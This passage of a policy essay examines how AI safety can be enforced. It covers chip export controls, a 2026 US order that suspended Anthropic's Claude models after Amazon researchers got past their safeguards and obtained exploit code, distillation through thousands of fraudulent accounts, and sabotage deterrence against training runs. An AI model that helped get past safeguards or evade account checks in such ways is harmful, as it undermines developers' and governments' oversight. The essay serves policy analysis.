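Critics say the controls are building up a Chinese chip industry that will make them useless. CSIS argues that they can delay China but not decisively block it, and that Beijing has used them to justify heavy investment in its own chip designers. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would raise its advanced capacity from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. But AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and a shortage of it limits Chinese output. China's drive for self-sufficiency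 also began years before 2022, so the controls can't be responsible for all of it.

Both sides can be right about different periods. Suppose the controls immediately halve China's computing power but raise its annual growth from 2-fold to 2.2-fold. China would need about seven years to catch up with where it would have been without controls. If growth rose to 2.5-fold, it would need about three. The delay is worth having for someone who expects the dangerous period to come within a few years. But the threat to withhold chips weakens as China learns to do without them.

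The threat of withholding chips may already be losing force. After the United States again allowed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, to China in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. A government that turns down chips has less to fear from being cut off. A group that wants to use chips to enforce safety should therefore attach safety conditions to chip sales while the target still wants to buy.

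### A state stops a domestic deployer

In June 2026, the American government used export controls against an American company. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. On June 12, the government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

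In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) also called it unprecedented.

A report by Amazon researchers triggered the order. They had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. If so, foreign users could still get the same help elsewhere despite the order.

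The government's case is harder to assess because the government published little evidence. A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic said the order gave no details of the national security concern.

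Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to quickly report serious ways around its safeguards.

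The episode shows that a government can stop a deployer within hours, and that the power to suspend a product is a far stronger threat than the fines in state law. If a suspended model brought in half the revenue of the illustrative $20 billion company, 19 days without it would cost up to $520 million, or 520 times California's maximum fine for a violation. The loss would be smaller if customers switched to the company's other models. The order also covered part of Anthropic's internal use, which the state laws barely cover, though American employees could legally have continued theirs.

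As a model for enforcement, the government's action skipped most of the steps in a graduated response. The government imposed a severe penalty on the evidence of one report, without publishing a standard or saying how the company could get the penalty lifted. It also penalised Anthropic, which had deliberately set its filters to block many harmless requests, while competitors' models with the same reported ability stayed on sale. This weakens the incentive to be careful. Nolan reports that officials later made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, so they didn't single out Anthropic for long.

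Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a legal process based on technical facts. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale would measure how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. Officials could use such a scale to decide which stage of a response fits the evidence, though developers shouldn't be the only people who write the scale.

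### Models that nobody can recall

An order like the one in June would do little against an open-weight model. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. Websites can remove the model and cloud companies can refuse to run it, but copies on private disks will remain. Running it takes at least 13 H100s just to hold the parameters, so checks on cloud customers could still hinder someone who wanted to run thousands of copies at once, though they wouldn't stop a small group with its own hardware.

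A developer can make one kind of limit harder to remove by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, 2026. The company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement, and users can train the missing material back in.

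Moonshot published the weights on November 4, twelve days after the release. A group that wants to influence such a model has to act before the weights are published. It could offer chips or access to its markets on condition that an evaluator first tries to retrain the model for hacking and finds that it stays below a set score. K3.1 Pro scored 81% without retraining, so it would probably have failed any demanding test. The offer would still give Moonshot a reason to remove more of the material, whereas the current American controls apply equally whether or not it does.

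After a model is published, the group can penalise only the publisher, the websites that host the model and the businesses that use it. Penalties on the publisher can deter the next release. Penalties on users work best against large companies, which have contracts and reputations to lose, and worst against criminals, who are the main concern.

Outsiders can also copy a model whose weights are secret. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training on American models' outputs. Distillation is common and isn't in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

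Cutting off access is difficult. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which could pass for ordinary use. Developers can look for accounts with similar questions or shared payment details, and check identities, but both measures inconvenience honest customers.

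Sources disagree about how much a complete block on access would achieve. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites an unnamed American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If those two people are right, even a complete block would only slow the outsiders.

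### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed sabotage as a much harsher deterrent in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power would let a rival build AI strong enough to dominate it, so each would sabotage a project that came close. If every state expects this, none can gain by racing ahead alone. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in this position.

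The possible attacks range from spying and secretly interfering with a training run, through cyberattacks on a data center or its power supply, to physical strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make this sequence clear in advance and to build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want inspections to reassure rivals that a project is harmless.

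Sabotage doesn't need the target's consent, and it could be used against a state that makes its own chips and ignores sanctions. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 without starting a war. But Iran replaced them within months, and it had no nuclear weapons to threaten its attackers with.

The main criticism is that the threat invites escalation, as Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under mutual assured destruction, each side can retaliate after an attack, so neither gains by striking first. But a saboteur has to strike before its rival finishes, so it has reason to act early and on uncertain evidence.

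False alarms would make this worse. Suppose a state makes a real bid for dominance in 2% of years. Its rival's intelligence service detects 90% of those bids, but also mistakes ordinary work for a bid in 5% of the other years. About 73% of its alarms would then be false. A government that struck at every alarm would usually attack a state that had done nothing unusual, and a nuclear-armed victim might respond in kind or worse.

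The threat of attack also weakens other forms of enforcement. A state that gives inspectors a full list of its data centers also gives its rivals a list of targets. If it expects an attack, it has a reason to hide or bury its most important sites, where inspectors are already least likely to find a breach.
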